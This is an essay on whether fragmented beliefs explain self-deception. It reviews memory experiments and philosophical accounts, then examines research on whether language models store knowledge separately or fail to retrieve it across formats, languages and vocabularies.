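The strongest evidence of grouping comes from *Reconsolidation of episodic memories*, in which Hupbach, Gomez and colleagues had college students learn a list of objects one day and a second list the next, with or without a reminder of the first. Bendaña and Mandelbaum describe a later version in more detail. The first list consisted of twenty everyday objects, such as a tennis ball and a stapler, which the experimenters put in a blue basket. The objects on the second list lay on a table. Before learning the second list, one group returned to the original room and answered a question about what they had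 done there. The other group learned it in a different room with a different experimenter.

When the people in the reminder group later tried to recall the first list, they included many objects from the second. They did not add objects from the first list when recalling the second. The group without a reminder made fewer mistakes, and about equally in both directions. Bendaña and Mandelbaum conclude that the reminder reopened the fragment containing the first list, so the new objects went into it, and that without the reminder, the new room opened a new fragment.

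This experiment comes closer than any of the others to the evidence required for a fragmentation account. The objects were unrelated, so nobody could infer one from another, and a single reminder affected how people later grouped many of them. The asymmetry also suggests that the second list was added to the first rather than the two getting mixed up.

Another possible explanation is that the reminder led people to connect the new objects with the first day as well as the second. Thinking back to the first day would then bring both lists to mind, while thinking back to the second day would bring back only the second. This explanation requires links between objects and days, but no boundary around either list. The mistakes also appeared only when the test took place a day later, which the rules for opening fragments don't explain.

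Replicating the result also "was not straightforward," according to *Intrusions in episodic memory*, which reports an attempt to repeat it and compare it with an explanation based on interference and matching surroundings. Even if the original finding is right, it concerns memory for which objects belonged to which day. People had no contradictory beliefs about the stapler, and the reminder caused too much integration rather than too little.

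Forgetting at doorways offers less support. In experiments by the psychologist Gabriel Radvansky and colleagues, people who carried an object into another room were more likely to forget what it was than people who walked just as far within one room. Bendaña and Mandelbaum think that the new room opens a new fragment. Returning to the first room should then reopen the old fragment, but Radvansky's team found that it did not improve people's memory. The psychologist Jessica McFadyen and colleagues later found that doorways often cause no forgetting.

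### Bad storage or bad search?

Bendaña and Mandelbaum don't know how to tell bad storage from a bad search. A library user who can't find a book has a similar problem. The book may be in a locked annex, or on the main shelves but listed wrongly in the catalog. If we remind a student about the correction to the fire report and she recalls it at once, we learn that her memory still contained it, but not whether the reminder gave her access to a second fragment or improved her search through a single store.

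We might learn more by trying to change a memory. If a belief has two copies, correcting one could leave the other unchanged, whereas a change to a single record should show up however the person retrieves it. Renewal, in which the old response survives unlearning, may not distinguish between these possibilities. It seems to fit two copies, but unlearning may instead add a new record, such as "no food in this room," to a single store without altering the old one. Brain evidence alone would not settle the matter, because Bendaña and Mandelbaum's claim is about which information the mind processes together, however the brain stores it.

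This uncertainty weakens Bendaña and Mandelbaum's version of fragmentation more than Elga and Rayo's, which makes no claim about how memory works. Yet even Bendaña and Mandelbaum would count a single memory store as two if every search of it stopped halfway, at the same place. Their view is then hard to distinguish from an access table plus a claim about causes that nobody yet knows how to test.

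The difference between a bad search and separate storage may not matter for predicting what Tom will say. If a bad search regularly misses everything he has learned on the bus, we can predict his answers as well as if that information were stored separately, where he couldn't reach it.

### Finding a group and a conflict together

The warehouse fire and sari cases are evidence of integration failure, though doubts about the correction could explain part of the warehouse fire case. Neither shows a stable boundary, meaning a lasting division that we can identify independently of the behavior it is supposed to explain. The two lists are tentative evidence of one, but they involve no conflicting beliefs. Renewal, the pairs of guesses and the doorways can be explained without integration failure or a stable boundary.

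One experiment could look for both. People would learn six unrelated facts about an invented town in one room, and a week later they would learn contradictory versions in another, with no mention of the first set. The experimenters would then take them to a third room and show them an unrelated object from one of the first two. If the object came from the first room, people should recall all six original facts and rely on them, even though they learned the other versions more recently. Next, the experimenters would show people both versions of one fact together and ask which was right. On Bendaña and Mandelbaum's theory, this should activate both fragments and make them merge, so the conflicts over the other five facts should begin to disappear too. If cues retrieve memories one at a time, people should correct only the fact they were asked about.

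## What turns a divided set of beliefs into self-deception?

Lewis corrected his beliefs about Princeton as soon as he considered them together, but Sam goes on believing that Sally is faithful even after his friend's report. If Sam's beliefs are fragmented too, something must keep the fragments apart despite this evidence, and the obvious candidate is his wish that she be faithful. A fragmentation account of self-deception has to explain how a wish can create or maintain a division. It also has to explain why most wishes don't, since Sam presumably accepts plenty of other bad news, such as from his dentist.

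### Davidson's boundary

Davidson (2004), in *Problems of Rationality*, argues that we can't explain irrationality without dividing the mind. He starts with how we ordinarily explain actions. We say that a man exercises because he wants to be healthy and believes that exercise will help. This desire and belief cause him to exercise and also give him a reason to. But Sam's wish that Sally be faithful may be a mental cause of his belief that she is without being a reason for it.

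One person's mental state can cause another's without being a reason for it, which is common and harmless. Davidson imagines growing a beautiful flower because he wants someone to come into his garden. The other person longs to see the flower and comes in. Davidson's wish caused that longing, but it was not the visitor's reason for anything, and the visitor may not have known about it. Davidson suggests that the same thing can happen within one person if the mind has partly independent parts. He would place a boundary between a mental cause and its effect wherever the cause is not a reason for the effect.

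In the kind of self-deception that interests Davidson most, one belief helps to cause its opposite. A man has evidence that inclines him to think he is bald. Because of this, he looks for evidence that he is not and plays down the rest, until he is inclined to believe that he is not bald. He has broken a rule he otherwise follows, to believe whatever all his evidence best supports. Similarly, the friend's report may incline Sam to suspect Sally, and this suspicion may drive him to explain the report away. The self-deceiver's unwelcome belief thus helps to sustain the welcome one, whereas Lewis had simply not put his conflicting beliefs together.

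Davidson can find the boundary only by finding the irrationality. He says he has nothing to add about how many divisions a mind has, how long they last or where they come from. *The irrational project* (Griffioen, 2010) quotes another passage, in which Davidson calls the boundaries "conceptual aids to the coherent description of genuine irrationalities." His test is also very easy to meet. Kunda's heavy coffee drinkers doubted the article about caffeine because they wanted it to be wrong, which was no reason to doubt it. Each of them would therefore have a boundary in her mind, although nothing suggests that she believed the article in some circumstances and not in others. Davidson's boundary marks where someone's reasoning went wrong, whereas a fragment concerns when beliefs are available.

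He does add one requirement we could check. Each part of the mind must contain a supporting structure of beliefs, expectations and desires, and be more consistent than the mind as a whole. To show that this holds for Sam, we would have to find the other beliefs that go with his suspicion.

### Heil's simpler explanation

John Heil objected in 1989 that Davidson's picture is needlessly complicated because simpler explanations are available. Amen's *Davidson on Irrationality and Division* discusses Heil's example, in which Heil insults someone called Wayne despite judging that, all things considered, he shouldn't. Heil explains this by saying that his desire to insult Wayne is stronger than its low rank among his reasons would suggest. We could likewise say that Sam's wish affects his beliefs more than he would approve of if he noticed.

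Amen replies that this does not explain the irrationality. Heil's better judgment, that he should keep quiet given all his reasons, is conditional. It does not contradict an outright judgment that insulting Wayne is desirable, which is how Davidson understands the intention to insult him. The two conflict only when combined with a principle Heil also accepts, that one should act on one's best judgment. Amen concludes that the principle and the intention must belong to different parts of the mind.

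This reply depends on Davidson's view that intentions are judgments. If intentions are not judgments, Heil contradicts himself no more than a driver who accepts the speed limit and exceeds it. Even if the view is right, Amen has shown only that a division would let us describe Heil without contradiction.

Heil and Amen also disagree about where the boundary would go. Heil reads Davidson as letting the desire belong to both parts of the mind, and finds the result implausible. Amen puts the desire and the intention in different parts, but is not completely sure that Davidson meant this. It is hard to think of anything we could observe about Heil, or about Wayne's effect on him, that would settle the disagreement. Heil's objection seems right, because the boundary is inferred from the irrationality it is supposed to explain.

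### Pears's protective subsystem

Pears gives the division a larger role. Griffioen explains his account with the example of Agnes, whose husband comes home late smelling of cheap perfume, but the account is easy to apply to Sam. Sam's main system contains everything he can consciously think about. A subsystem just below consciousness contains the cautionary belief that he trusts Sally only because he wants to. If this belief entered the main system, he would probably change his mind, so the subsystem, which has formed around his wish, keeps it out. The subsystem does not even have to contain the belief that Sally is unfaithful. Because the cautionary belief is close to consciousness, new evidence may briefly draw his attention to it, which would explain any anxiety he feels when friends mention Mr. Jones.

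The philosopher Mark Johnston (not the Johnston who wrote about the smoker) asked in *Self-Deception and the Nature of Mind* (1988) why one subsystem should want to deceive another. Sam's wish explains why he would like to believe in Sally, but the subsystem needs its own motive for making him believe. Perhaps it wants to protect him. Griffioen doubts that this explanation works in general, citing a partygoer who persuades himself that he can have one more drink before driving home. A subsystem concerned for his welfare would surely have stopped him.

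Pears insists that a subsystem has only some of the features of an agent, but Griffioen thinks this leaves him with a dilemma. If the subsystem understands its reasons and acts on them, it is a small agent, and Sam is again being described as a committee. If it doesn't, it is a mechanism that affects what Sam believes, and nothing in Sam is deceiving on purpose.

Pears's boundary is easier to find than Davidson's, at least on the conscious side. We can ask Sam what he is thinking, so we have some evidence about what is accessible to his consciousness that does not depend on whether he is being irrational. But Pears assigns to the subsystem whatever else we need to explain Sam's speech and behavior. We infer the cautionary belief, the motive and the strategy from the same conduct they are supposed to explain.

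William Talbott suggested a standard that would avoid this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he allowed only "innocent" divisions, meaning those we already need to explain behavior unrelated to self-deception. Memory fragments could meet this standard, since experimenters can look for them with lists of objects and invented towns. If they found stable boundaries between fragments, a defender of fragmentation could explain Sam's case by adding only a motive.

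### Why only some unwelcome truths?

Adding a motive brings back the question Talbott raised about Don's article, which was why wishes bias some beliefs and not others. Philosophers call this the selectivity problem. Like Talbott, José Bermúdez explained the difference by an intention, in his case an intention to acquire the belief. But this doesn't solve the problem, because we would then have to explain why people form such an intention in some cases and not others.

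Mele answered that it depends on which mistake the person is more anxious to avoid. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with Josh, who loves a certain chocolate and wants it not to come from exploited farmers. No other chocolate gives him the same pleasure, so he would lose a lot by giving it up by mistake, and he needs strong evidence to be convinced that the farmers are exploited. If he worked for a group that campaigns against exploitation, he would lose his credibility by eating the wrong chocolate. He might want the farmers not to be exploited just as much, but he would examine the evidence more carefully.

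This is a good answer because we can find out where Josh works before we find out what he believes. Critics reply that someone can meet these conditions without deceiving himself. Some philosophers add that self-deception is more likely when the evidence is ambiguous and the person feels unable to cope with the truth. We could also measure both of these before we find out what the person believes.

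Roşu (2023), in *Agency After the Fact*, proposes instead that people protect the beliefs that explain the most for them. After bad feedback on a project, someone may decide that the task was harder than it looked or that the evaluator was incompetent, and keep believing in their own ability. Sam's belief that Sally is faithful might likewise explain much of his life. But Lewis's belief that Nassau Street ran east-west must have helped explain many of his walks, and he gave it up without a struggle. People seem to protect a belief that explains a lot only if they also care about the explanation.

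A fragmentation account can adopt any of these answers, but it must also explain how the cost, the fear or the attachment affects where beliefs are stored or when they become available.

### Moving a belief out of the way

Bendaña and Mandelbaum describe one such way, which they call sequestering. On their account, the mind relieves the discomfort of a conflict by moving one of the beliefs to another fragment. This cuts the belief's connections to others, so it is less likely to become active again. The mind then leaves inactive fragments alone unless something triggers a search for them. No subsystem has to plan any of this, so Johnston's question about the subsystem's motive does not arise.

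Discomfort alone does not explain which belief changes. Sam could relieve the discomfort just as well by giving up his belief in Sally. Bendaña and Mandelbaum suggest that people tend to get rid of whichever belief they identify with less, which would protect their good opinion of themselves.

Bendaña and Mandelbaum find support in experiments on effort. People who had to endure stronger electric shocks to join a group liked the group more than people who endured weaker ones. The shocks had no such effect when they had nothing to do with joining. Bendaña and Mandelbaum think that people reason unconsciously that only an idiot would suffer so much for a group he did not like, that they are not idiots, and that they must therefore like the group. People with low self-esteem, who are more ready to think themselves stupid, do not show the effect. Sam could reason in the same way that he has trusted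 Sally for years, that only a fool would trust an unfaithful wife, and that he is no fool, so Sally must be faithful. If this is what keeps his belief in place, a man with a lower opinion of himself should find it easier to accept that his wife is having an affair.

These experiments are good evidence that a threat to people's opinion of themselves can change what they believe or like, but not that people sequester beliefs. The people who had suffered for the group reported liking it more, but they may simply have changed their minds. To find a sequestered belief, experimenters would have to show that the old dislike still guided these people in some other setting.

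Bendaña and Mandelbaum also doubt that people ever erase a belief just because the evidence turns against it. If so, when Lewis corrected his map, he may only have moved his old belief about the street to another fragment. Every change of mind would then leave a person with divided beliefs, and most of these divisions would have nothing to do with self-deception. Sam would differ from Lewis in moving a belief that his evidence supports, and in moving it because it is unwelcome.

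Egan's earlier article, *Seeing and Believing* (2008), gives a different reason for a mind to be fragmented. Some of the ways people form beliefs are unreliable, especially if they automatically believe whatever they perceive or hear. A false belief that spread through the whole mind would corrupt many others. Fragmentation can limit the damage by confining the false belief to one part of the mind.

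This is a plausible benefit, but it does not supply the motive that self-deception needs. These compartments would separate beliefs by how reliable their sources were. If Sam kept his friend's report apart because it was gossip, he should also keep apart equally weak gossip that Sally had spent the evening at her sister's. If he isolates only the bad news, the unreliability of gossip can't be the reason. A defender might add that Sam's wish makes his friend seem less reliable than he is. But then the wish makes Sam misread the evidence, as Mele says, and the compartment only stores the result.

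### Four explanations of Sam

As Mele tells the story, Sam's behavior fits several accounts equally well. To separate them, we have to change something and see what he does. Suppose first that Sam is biased but suspicious, and is 80 percent confident in Sally wherever he is. On a fragmentation account, he is 99 percent confident among friends at a restaurant and 5 percent confident at home on a late evening. A third possibility, which Tamar Gendler has defended, is that he knows the truth and pretends otherwise, even to himself. In that case he is 5 percent confident everywhere but usually talks and acts as if Sally were faithful. (The numbers are invented.)

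The fragmentation account comes in two versions. In one, Sam's beliefs stay apart for the same ordinary reason as Lewis's. In the other, Sam's wish keeps separating them.

| What we change | Bias with suspicion | Fragmentation without a motive | Fragmentation with a motive | Pretense or in-between belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cost of wrongly trusting Sally | He makes the same choice everywhere, and stops trusting her once the cost is high enough | He takes risks on her at the restaurant that he refuses at home | The same, until the cost outweighs the comfort of believing in her | He refuses even modest risks everywhere |
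| An irrelevant feature of the setting | His confidence changes little | His answers switch | His answers switch | His answers stay the same if his audience does |
| His wish that she be faithful disappears | His confidence falls everywhere | His answers still switch | His answers stop switching once the evidence comes up again | He stops pretending |
| Decisive evidence of an affair, given only at home | He stops vouching for her everywhere | He vouches for her at the restaurant until someone reminds him, and then stops for good | He vouches for her at the restaurant, and starts again after a reminder | He may go on vouching for her, but he risks nothing on it |

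The last column gives the predictions for pretense. Porcher prefers in-between belief, which predicts nothing here until someone lists what Sam is disposed to do in each situation, and that list already includes the behavior to be predicted.

Putting money at stake makes the first row more precise. An accountant texts Sam an offer to move some savings into Sally's name. He will gain $1,000 if she is faithful and lose $2,000 if she is not, and he has to answer immediately and in private. If he is biased but suspicious, accepting is worth 0.8 × $1,000 − 0.2 × $2,000 = $400 on average, so he accepts both at home and at the restaurant. If he is pretending, accepting is worth 0.05 × $1,000 − 0.95 × $2,000 = −$1,850, so he refuses in both places. If his beliefs are fragmented, he refuses at home for the same reason, but he accepts at the restaurant, where accepting is worth 0.99 × $1,000 − 0.01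 × $2,000 = $970.

The size of the loss matters. If Sam stood to lose $10,000, accepting would be worth −$1,200 to the biased Sam, and he would refuse everywhere, just like the Sam who pretends. The fragmented Sam would still accept at the restaurant, where the offer would be worth $890. Lynch's account would then have difficulty explaining the fragmented Sam, because it gives him a single degree of confidence. A defender of the version with a motive could avoid refutation by saying that Sam might stop protecting his belief when it became too expensive. Unless the defender specifies beforehand how expensive that is, this version will fit whatever Sam does.

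For the second row, the accountant's message should arrive on quiet afternoons, when Sam is alone in the empty restaurant or in his hallway. Neither place provides evidence about Sally. The hallway might remind a biased Sam of her late evenings and lower his confidence from 80 percent to 70, but it should not reverse his answer. As before, a reversal would be better evidence of a fragment if an unrelated memory came back with it.

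Both versions of fragmentation make the same prediction here, so changing the room can't show whether a wish is involved. A view that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Chan and Rowbottom makes nearly the same prediction. On this view, a husband's confidence may collapse when he meets threatening evidence, and his despair then directs his attention to signs of his wife's love until his confidence recovers. If the hallway regularly set off this cycle, Sam would seem to have two fragments. The fourth row would help distinguish these views, because a man with one changing degree of confidence should bring what he learned at home to the restaurant.

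In that row, Sam finds a letter at home from Mr. Jones that leaves no room for doubt. If fragmentation alone explains his behavior, he should stop vouching for Sally as soon as a friend at the restaurant reminds him of the letter, as Lewis would have corrected his map. If his wish maintains the division, he may admit the affair to his friend that evening and yet vouch for her again a week later. He might also have heard at home, the evening he found the letter, that the library had closed. Fragmentation without a motive gives us no reason to expect him to remember this at the restaurant more easily than the letter. If his wish keeps only the letter from coming to mind there, he should remember the library's closing in both places.

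### What has been tested

Experimenters have studied the third row most. Kunda's readers, the people who misidentified voices after failing at a task, the students with their arms in cold water, and the people who suffered to join a group all responded to a motive. But bias, pretense and fragmentation with a motive all predict that changing what people want will change what they say. These results therefore count only against the idea that fragmentation without a motive could explain self-deception by itself.

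The evidence that irrelevant features of the setting matter comes from the experiments on renewal and on lists of objects. These involved bells, food and staplers, and nobody had a reason to prefer one answer to another. None of the experiments offered people the same risky choice in two settings, so nobody has tested the prediction about the consequences of error, which most clearly distinguishes bias from fragmentation. None of them varied both the motive and the setting either, which would show whether a wish makes people's answers depend more on where they are.

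The warehouse fire comes closest to the fourth row, but the questions changed while the setting stayed the same, and the correction was not decisive for any students who doubted it. The students also had no reason to want paint in the closet.

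## Do language models store knowledge separately or fail to retrieve it?

None of the experiments on people showed whether a neglected fact was in a separate store or in a single store that people searched badly, and Bendaña and Mandelbaum did not know how to find out. The question is easier to study in language models because researchers can choose the text a model learns from, retrain it with one thing changed, and switch off parts of it while it answers.

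A language model predicts text. It turns each token, which is a word or piece of a word, into a list of numbers, transforms those numbers in a series of layers, and then gives a probability to every token that could come next. The calculations depend on weights, which are numbers that training adjusts slightly after each batch of text. The model holds the fact that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club in weights that it also uses for many other facts, not in a labeled entry. Whether it produces the fact depends on the text before the answer. So if it answers one question about that gig and not another, calling its knowledge fragmented could mean two things. It may have separate representations of the fact for different kinds of text, with one of them missing or weak, or it may have one representation that it fails to retrieve when asked the second question.

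### Facts that come back with the page they came from

Many failures look like failures of retrieval. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the Wikipedia passage up to the word before the answer and let it continue, or they replaced the last sentence of the passage with a question. They counted the fact as encoded if the model was right in more than half of eight attempts at either task. Then they asked four questions without the passage. Two followed the order of the passage, such as where Oasis played its first gig, and two reversed it, such as which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk. They counted a fact as known only if the model passed on all four.

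GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, among the leading models at the time, had encoded 95 to 98 percent of the facts. But when models of this class had to answer immediately, they failed to recall 26 to 34 percent of them. When they could write out reasoning first, which developers call thinking, they still failed on 11 to 12 percent. The Wikipedia passage seems to help a model as his mother's kitchen helps Tom, by bringing back something he would not have recalled elsewhere.

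The comparison exaggerates the difference, because a model had to pass only one of two tests to count as having encoded a fact but all four to count as knowing it. A model with a 95 percent chance of passing each test, independent of the others, would count as knowing only 81 percent of the facts. The passages, which average 116 words, also provide more clues than a short question, just as the name "Gretl" helps Lucille. Calderon and colleagues chose answers that would be hard to guess from the passage, but a passage can help a model recall an answer without giving it away.

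The comparison of popular and rare facts is more convincing. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5 percent of the facts from the most visited fifth of the pages and 94.5 percent of those from the least visited fifth. It could directly recall 84.6 percent of the encoded popular facts but only 63.3 percent of the encoded rare ones. A strict test may magnify this difference in recall but does not create it.

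Rephrasing the questions made no significant difference in any of 104 comparisons, so an access table for a model would not need a row for each wording. A table with that many rows would become the list of overly specific dispositions that Elga and Rayo warn against.

Thinking helped most with facts that a model had already encoded. When they used thinking, models designed for it recovered 40 to 65 percent of the encoded facts that they could not recall directly, but at most 20 percent of the facts they had not encoded. This suggests that thinking mainly helps a model retrieve facts it has stored. If it mainly helped the model infer answers from other facts, the model would presumably have recovered more of the facts it had not encoded.

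Extra time to think helps the models, but it is a poor test of whether they were slow rather than fragmented, as Onofri suspects Lewis was. Whatever a model writes while thinking becomes part of the text before its answer. A model that starts to think about Oasis may write something close to the Wikipedia passage, and so recreate the conditions in which it answers easily.

### Jack's problem in language models

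Jack can say where Beatrice Ogden lives but not who lives in 23-H. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, found the same one-way pattern in models that are now old. They trained GPT-3 further on invented facts, such as that Daphne Barrington is the director of "A Journey Through Time," and always kept each fact's name and description in the same order. When the description came first in training, the model could give the name from the description 96.7 percent of the time, but the description from the name only 0.1 percent of the time. When the name came first, the model could give the description from the name 50 percent of the time, but it never gave the right name from the description, and it rated that name no more probable than a random one.

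"The Reversal Curse" also reports a milder version of this failure with real people. GPT-4 could identify a celebrity's parent 79 percent of the time, but given those parents, it could identify the child only 33 percent of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name her son. The models easily reversed a sentence that was in the prompt, so they were not simply bad at logic.

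More recent models do much better with real facts. In the tests by Calderon and colleagues, GPT-5 directly recalled 82.9 percent of encoded facts when the question followed the original order and 74 percent when the question reversed that order. Thinking reduced the difference from 9 points to 2. But GPT-5 may have read many of these facts in both orders, whereas Berglund and colleagues controlled the order. GPT-5's scores show that the problem matters less in practice, but they don't show that a model can now reverse a fact it has read in only one order.

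Calderon and colleagues think this is a problem of retrieval rather than storage, because the models did as well on reversed questions as on direct ones when the questions were multiple-choice. They infer that the models have the association in both directions, so that a model that can pick Oasis from a list must have a link from the Boardwalk to Oasis.

That doesn't follow, because a model that had stored only the step from Oasis to the Boardwalk could still pick Oasis out of four bands by trying each one and seeing which led to the Boardwalk. In the same way, someone with an ordinary telephone book can quickly find out which of four people has a certain number by looking up each name.

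Research on training also suggests that the reverse direction is missing from the weights. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves, for a simplified model, that training on facts in one order leaves the weights needed for the reverse question at zero. Some training methods avoid the problem by making a model fill in missing words from the text on both sides. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) found that these methods work only if they make the model predict both members of the pair. Even then, the model's internal activity looked as though it had stored the two directions as separate entries, like adding a reverse telephone book rather than learning to use the original backward.

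### Facts learned in one language

Researchers can also vary the language of a question. In *ECLeKTic*, Goldman, Shaham and colleagues (2025) wrote 384 questions from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one of 12 languages, then translated each question into the other 11. One was a German article about Tobias Meister, who usually dubs Brad Pitt's characters in German. When Gemini 2.0 Pro answered a question correctly in the language of the article, it also answered correctly in another language 65 percent of the time.

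They then tested a smaller model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, with hints. It scored 62.3 percent without any, 70 percent when told the language of the article, and 75.8 percent when given the article's title in that language. The language hint is more interesting because it doesn't include anything about Brad Pitt or dubbing. The word "German" could help with any fact from the German articles, as we would expect if facts a model learned in German tended to become available together. But the hint also makes a German name a better guess, which may explain some of the improvement.

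Newer models have improved less than their scores suggest. On the same measure, *Are Multilingual Models Improving?* (Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues, 2026) reports 78 percent for Gemini 3 Flash and 67 percent for Claude Opus 4.7. The researchers also point out a flaw in the measure. If a model has a 50 percent chance of answering each question correctly in any language, it will get only half the questions it got right in German right in Hindi too, so it will score 50 percent even though the language makes no difference. They therefore asked each question ten times in each language and compared the success rates. On this corrected measure, where 100 means that the language makes no difference, Gemini 3 Flash scores 84.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 scores 73.5.

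Recent models score close to 100 on school mathematics, but Bajpai and colleagues think progress on facts has stalled. Facts also transfer less well between languages with different scripts. The average score was 79.1 when the two languages shared a script and 61.7 when they did not, but in mathematics the script made almost no difference.

The division may therefore have more to do with spelling than with language. Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts*, found that a correct answer was 12 to 13 percentage points more likely when the question shared a script with the original language. Once they accounted for this, asking in the original language made no significant difference. A Spanish or Indonesian question contains the name "Brad Pitt" in the same letters as the German article, but a Hindi question does not.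 When they began a model's thinking with the important name in its original spelling, accuracy rose by an average of 2.1 points for questions in a different script and 0.5 points for the others. This small improvement suggests that models sometimes fail because they do not connect two spellings of a name.

All this assumes that a model has read little about Tobias Meister outside German, which is hard to check. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) avoids the assumption by removing Persian text about certain people and things from a model's further training. The model's transfer score from English to Persian was 39.9 percent, so most of what it had learned in English was unavailable in Persian. But some of the missing facts must be in the weights, because in *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026), recall on Goldman and colleagues'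 questions rose from 38.4 to 50.6 percent when a model explored each question through several languages.

These results show that changing the language can make a model fail to state a fact it can state in another language. They don't show whether the model has one representation that is hard to retrieve when it is prompted in Hindi, or a German representation with no Hindi counterpart. Researchers can't tell how much knowledge a model duplicates across languages without knowing how much it could have shared.

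### One English, eight vocabularies

In *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*, Howe and Wingate (2026) trained small models on ordinary English web pages but gave them several complete vocabularies, so the models could have shared almost everything they learned across vocabularies. A model receives each token as a number. If "apple" is number 500 in a vocabulary of 16,384 tokens, it is number 16,884 in the second vocabulary and 33,268 in the third. The model can learn that these are the same word only because they occur in the same kinds of sentences. An efficient model would learn English once and treat the vocabularies as different ways of writing it, while a fully compartmentalized model would learn English again for each vocabulary.

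The models came too close to the second result. One model with eight vocabularies needed five times as much training as a model with a single vocabulary to predict text as accurately. If it had shared nothing across vocabularies, it might have needed about eight times as much, since each vocabulary got only an eighth of the text. The extra training needed grew with the number of vocabularies in models of six sizes, from about a million weights to nearly a billion.

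Even with more training, the models with more vocabularies leveled off at a worse score. Howe and Wingate think that the duplicates used up the models' limited capacity. This is plausible, especially since the models did worse even though the extra vocabularies made them larger. With eight vocabularies, for example, one model grew from 14.7 million weights to 73.4 million. When they filled a second vocabulary with random noise instead of English or Russian, the model learned English as efficiently as before, so a second vocabulary takes up capacity only if it contains something to learn.

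At the start of training, each token normally gets its own random list of numbers. When Howe and Wingate instead gave all copies of each word the same starting numbers, the disadvantage of having several vocabularies disappeared, even though the copies could drift apart later. They also copied the vocabulary of a model that had already learned English, and restored its performance with only 2 percent as much training again. A model can therefore use one representation of English for several vocabularies, but ordinary training does not reliably produce it. The architecture does not require the division, which comes from how the model learned.

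To show the models that the vocabularies were equivalent, Howe and Wingate added "translations" to the training text, in which a passage appeared first in one vocabulary and then in another. The models soon predicted the second version almost perfectly, but with most numbers of vocabularies, the translations recovered none of the lost performance. They helped with eight vocabularies, though in the largest model only when they made up about half of the training text. Directly rewarding a model for representing the two versions alike recovered more than 80 percent of the lost performance with six or eight vocabularies, but none with two. Howe and Wingate do not know why more vocabularies are easier to unify.

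The model fails to integrate the two vocabularies. It can translate any passage from one into the other, but what it learns about English in one helps it little in the other. Bendaña and Mandelbaum proposed that two conflicting fragments merge when a reminder activates both. Translation repeatedly brings the two vocabularies together, usually without merging them. In these models at least, using two bodies of information together is not enough to unify them. This does not refute the proposal, because the vocabularies do not conflict.

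### Comparing a model with one that is divided on purpose

With real text, nobody knows in advance how much a model ought to share between two formats, such as English and Chinese. Howe and Wingate propose training the same kind of model three times. The single-format model is trained on one format alone, which shows how well it can do without competition. The joint model is trained on both formats with an ordinary shared vocabulary, and the forced-separation model is trained on both with a separate vocabulary for each. If the joint model does about as well as the single-format model, it is sharing a great deal. If it does only as well as the forced-separation model, it is sharing little, and if it does even worse, the formats are interfering with each other.

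We lacked this kind of evidence for Sam and Tom, because we inferred their fragments from the answers we wanted to explain. Howe and Wingate instead compare a model with another model that they have divided themselves. But the comparison measures only how much two formats share overall and does not identify which facts belong together.

They tried it on models trained on English and Chinese Wikipedia. The joint model did only slightly better than the one with forced separation, and its advantage shrank quickly as training went on, so it seems to have learned the two languages largely separately. But English and Chinese use different scripts and share few tokens, so their vocabularies were mostly separate even in the joint run. Spanish and Indonesian would be a better test of whether a shared vocabulary helps.

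The most surprising result came from invented biographies. Howe and Wingate made up 15,000 people, with birthplaces, employers and so on, and presented the same facts as short biographies and as pairs of questions and answers. They then tested how often a model could complete a fact in a biography:

| Training | Facts recalled in biographies |
|---|---|
| Biographies only | 83.8% |
| Biographies and questions, separate vocabularies | 51.5% |
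| Biographies and questions, shared vocabulary | 18.8% |

The joint model did much worse than the separated one, even though every question it learned to answer contained a fact that it needed for a biography, because the formats competed for the same limited capacity. Questions and answers are less ambiguous than biographies, and the models learned them almost perfectly in every run that included them. With a shared vocabulary, learning the questions seems to have displaced what the model needed for the biographies. Separate vocabularies partly protected the biographies, but they also gave the model some extra weights, which may account for part of the advantage.

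The joint model has a simple access table: it can recall nearly every fact when asked a question, but fewer than one in five when completing a biography. The leading models in Calderon and colleagues' tests showed the opposite pattern, recalling more from a passage than from a question. So which format works better for retrieval depends on what the model learned and on what competed with it.

These experiments have limits. The largest model had about a billion weights, far fewer than the leading models, and the problem may shrink as models grow. Howe and Wingate ran most conditions only once, though the biography results are averages of three runs. The formats also contained the same facts, so a model that learns twice where someone was born wastes capacity without having conflicting beliefs about it.

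### Heads that choose between reality and James

A model often has to choose between information from its training and information in the prompt. *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of AI agents that looks for mechanisms inside language models, and the system found one that may help make this choice. The agents told models that James believes the 2026 World Cup final is held in Los Angeles, although it is held in New Jersey. They then asked either where the final is actually held or where James thinks it is held, and checked which of the two places the model assigned a higher probability.

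In Pythia-1B, a small model with public weights, the answers depended on a few attention heads, components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. When the agents switched off one head, accuracy about James's beliefs fell from 86 to 34 percent, while accuracy about reality stayed at 71 percent. When they switched off three other heads, accuracy about reality fell from 78 to 21 percent, and accuracy about James's beliefs rose to 100 percent. Switching off random heads made little difference. Guessing would score 50 percent, so a score of 21 percent means the model was usually giving James's opinion as the truth.

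Wang and colleagues call these "belief heads," which may overstate what they do. The prompt states what James believes, so the model only has to copy "Los Angeles" to answer correctly. The single head may just help it copy, and the other three may help it recall the fact instead. Showing that the heads have anything to do with belief would require stories that never state James's belief, so that the model has to infer it.

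Even so, the heads may explain how a situation selects the information that guides an answer, which an access table does not show. Wang and colleagues also used the heads to change answers. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that detects a property from a model's internal activity, to identify which kind of question the model was answering, and then amplified the matching heads. This improved Pythia-1B's accuracy by 8.8 points, compared with 3.1 points for a hint in the prompt.

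The mechanism is less clear-cut in larger models. In Pythia-2.8B, answers about reality depended on about 25 heads. Wang and colleagues could test only the outputs of the leading commercial models, not their internal workings. GPT-5.4 was always right about reality but only 49.3 percent accurate about what the other person believed, so it often reported the fact instead of the person's false belief. A model can correctly report James's belief without sharing it, so these heads do not give us a case of dual belief.

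### When both versions are available

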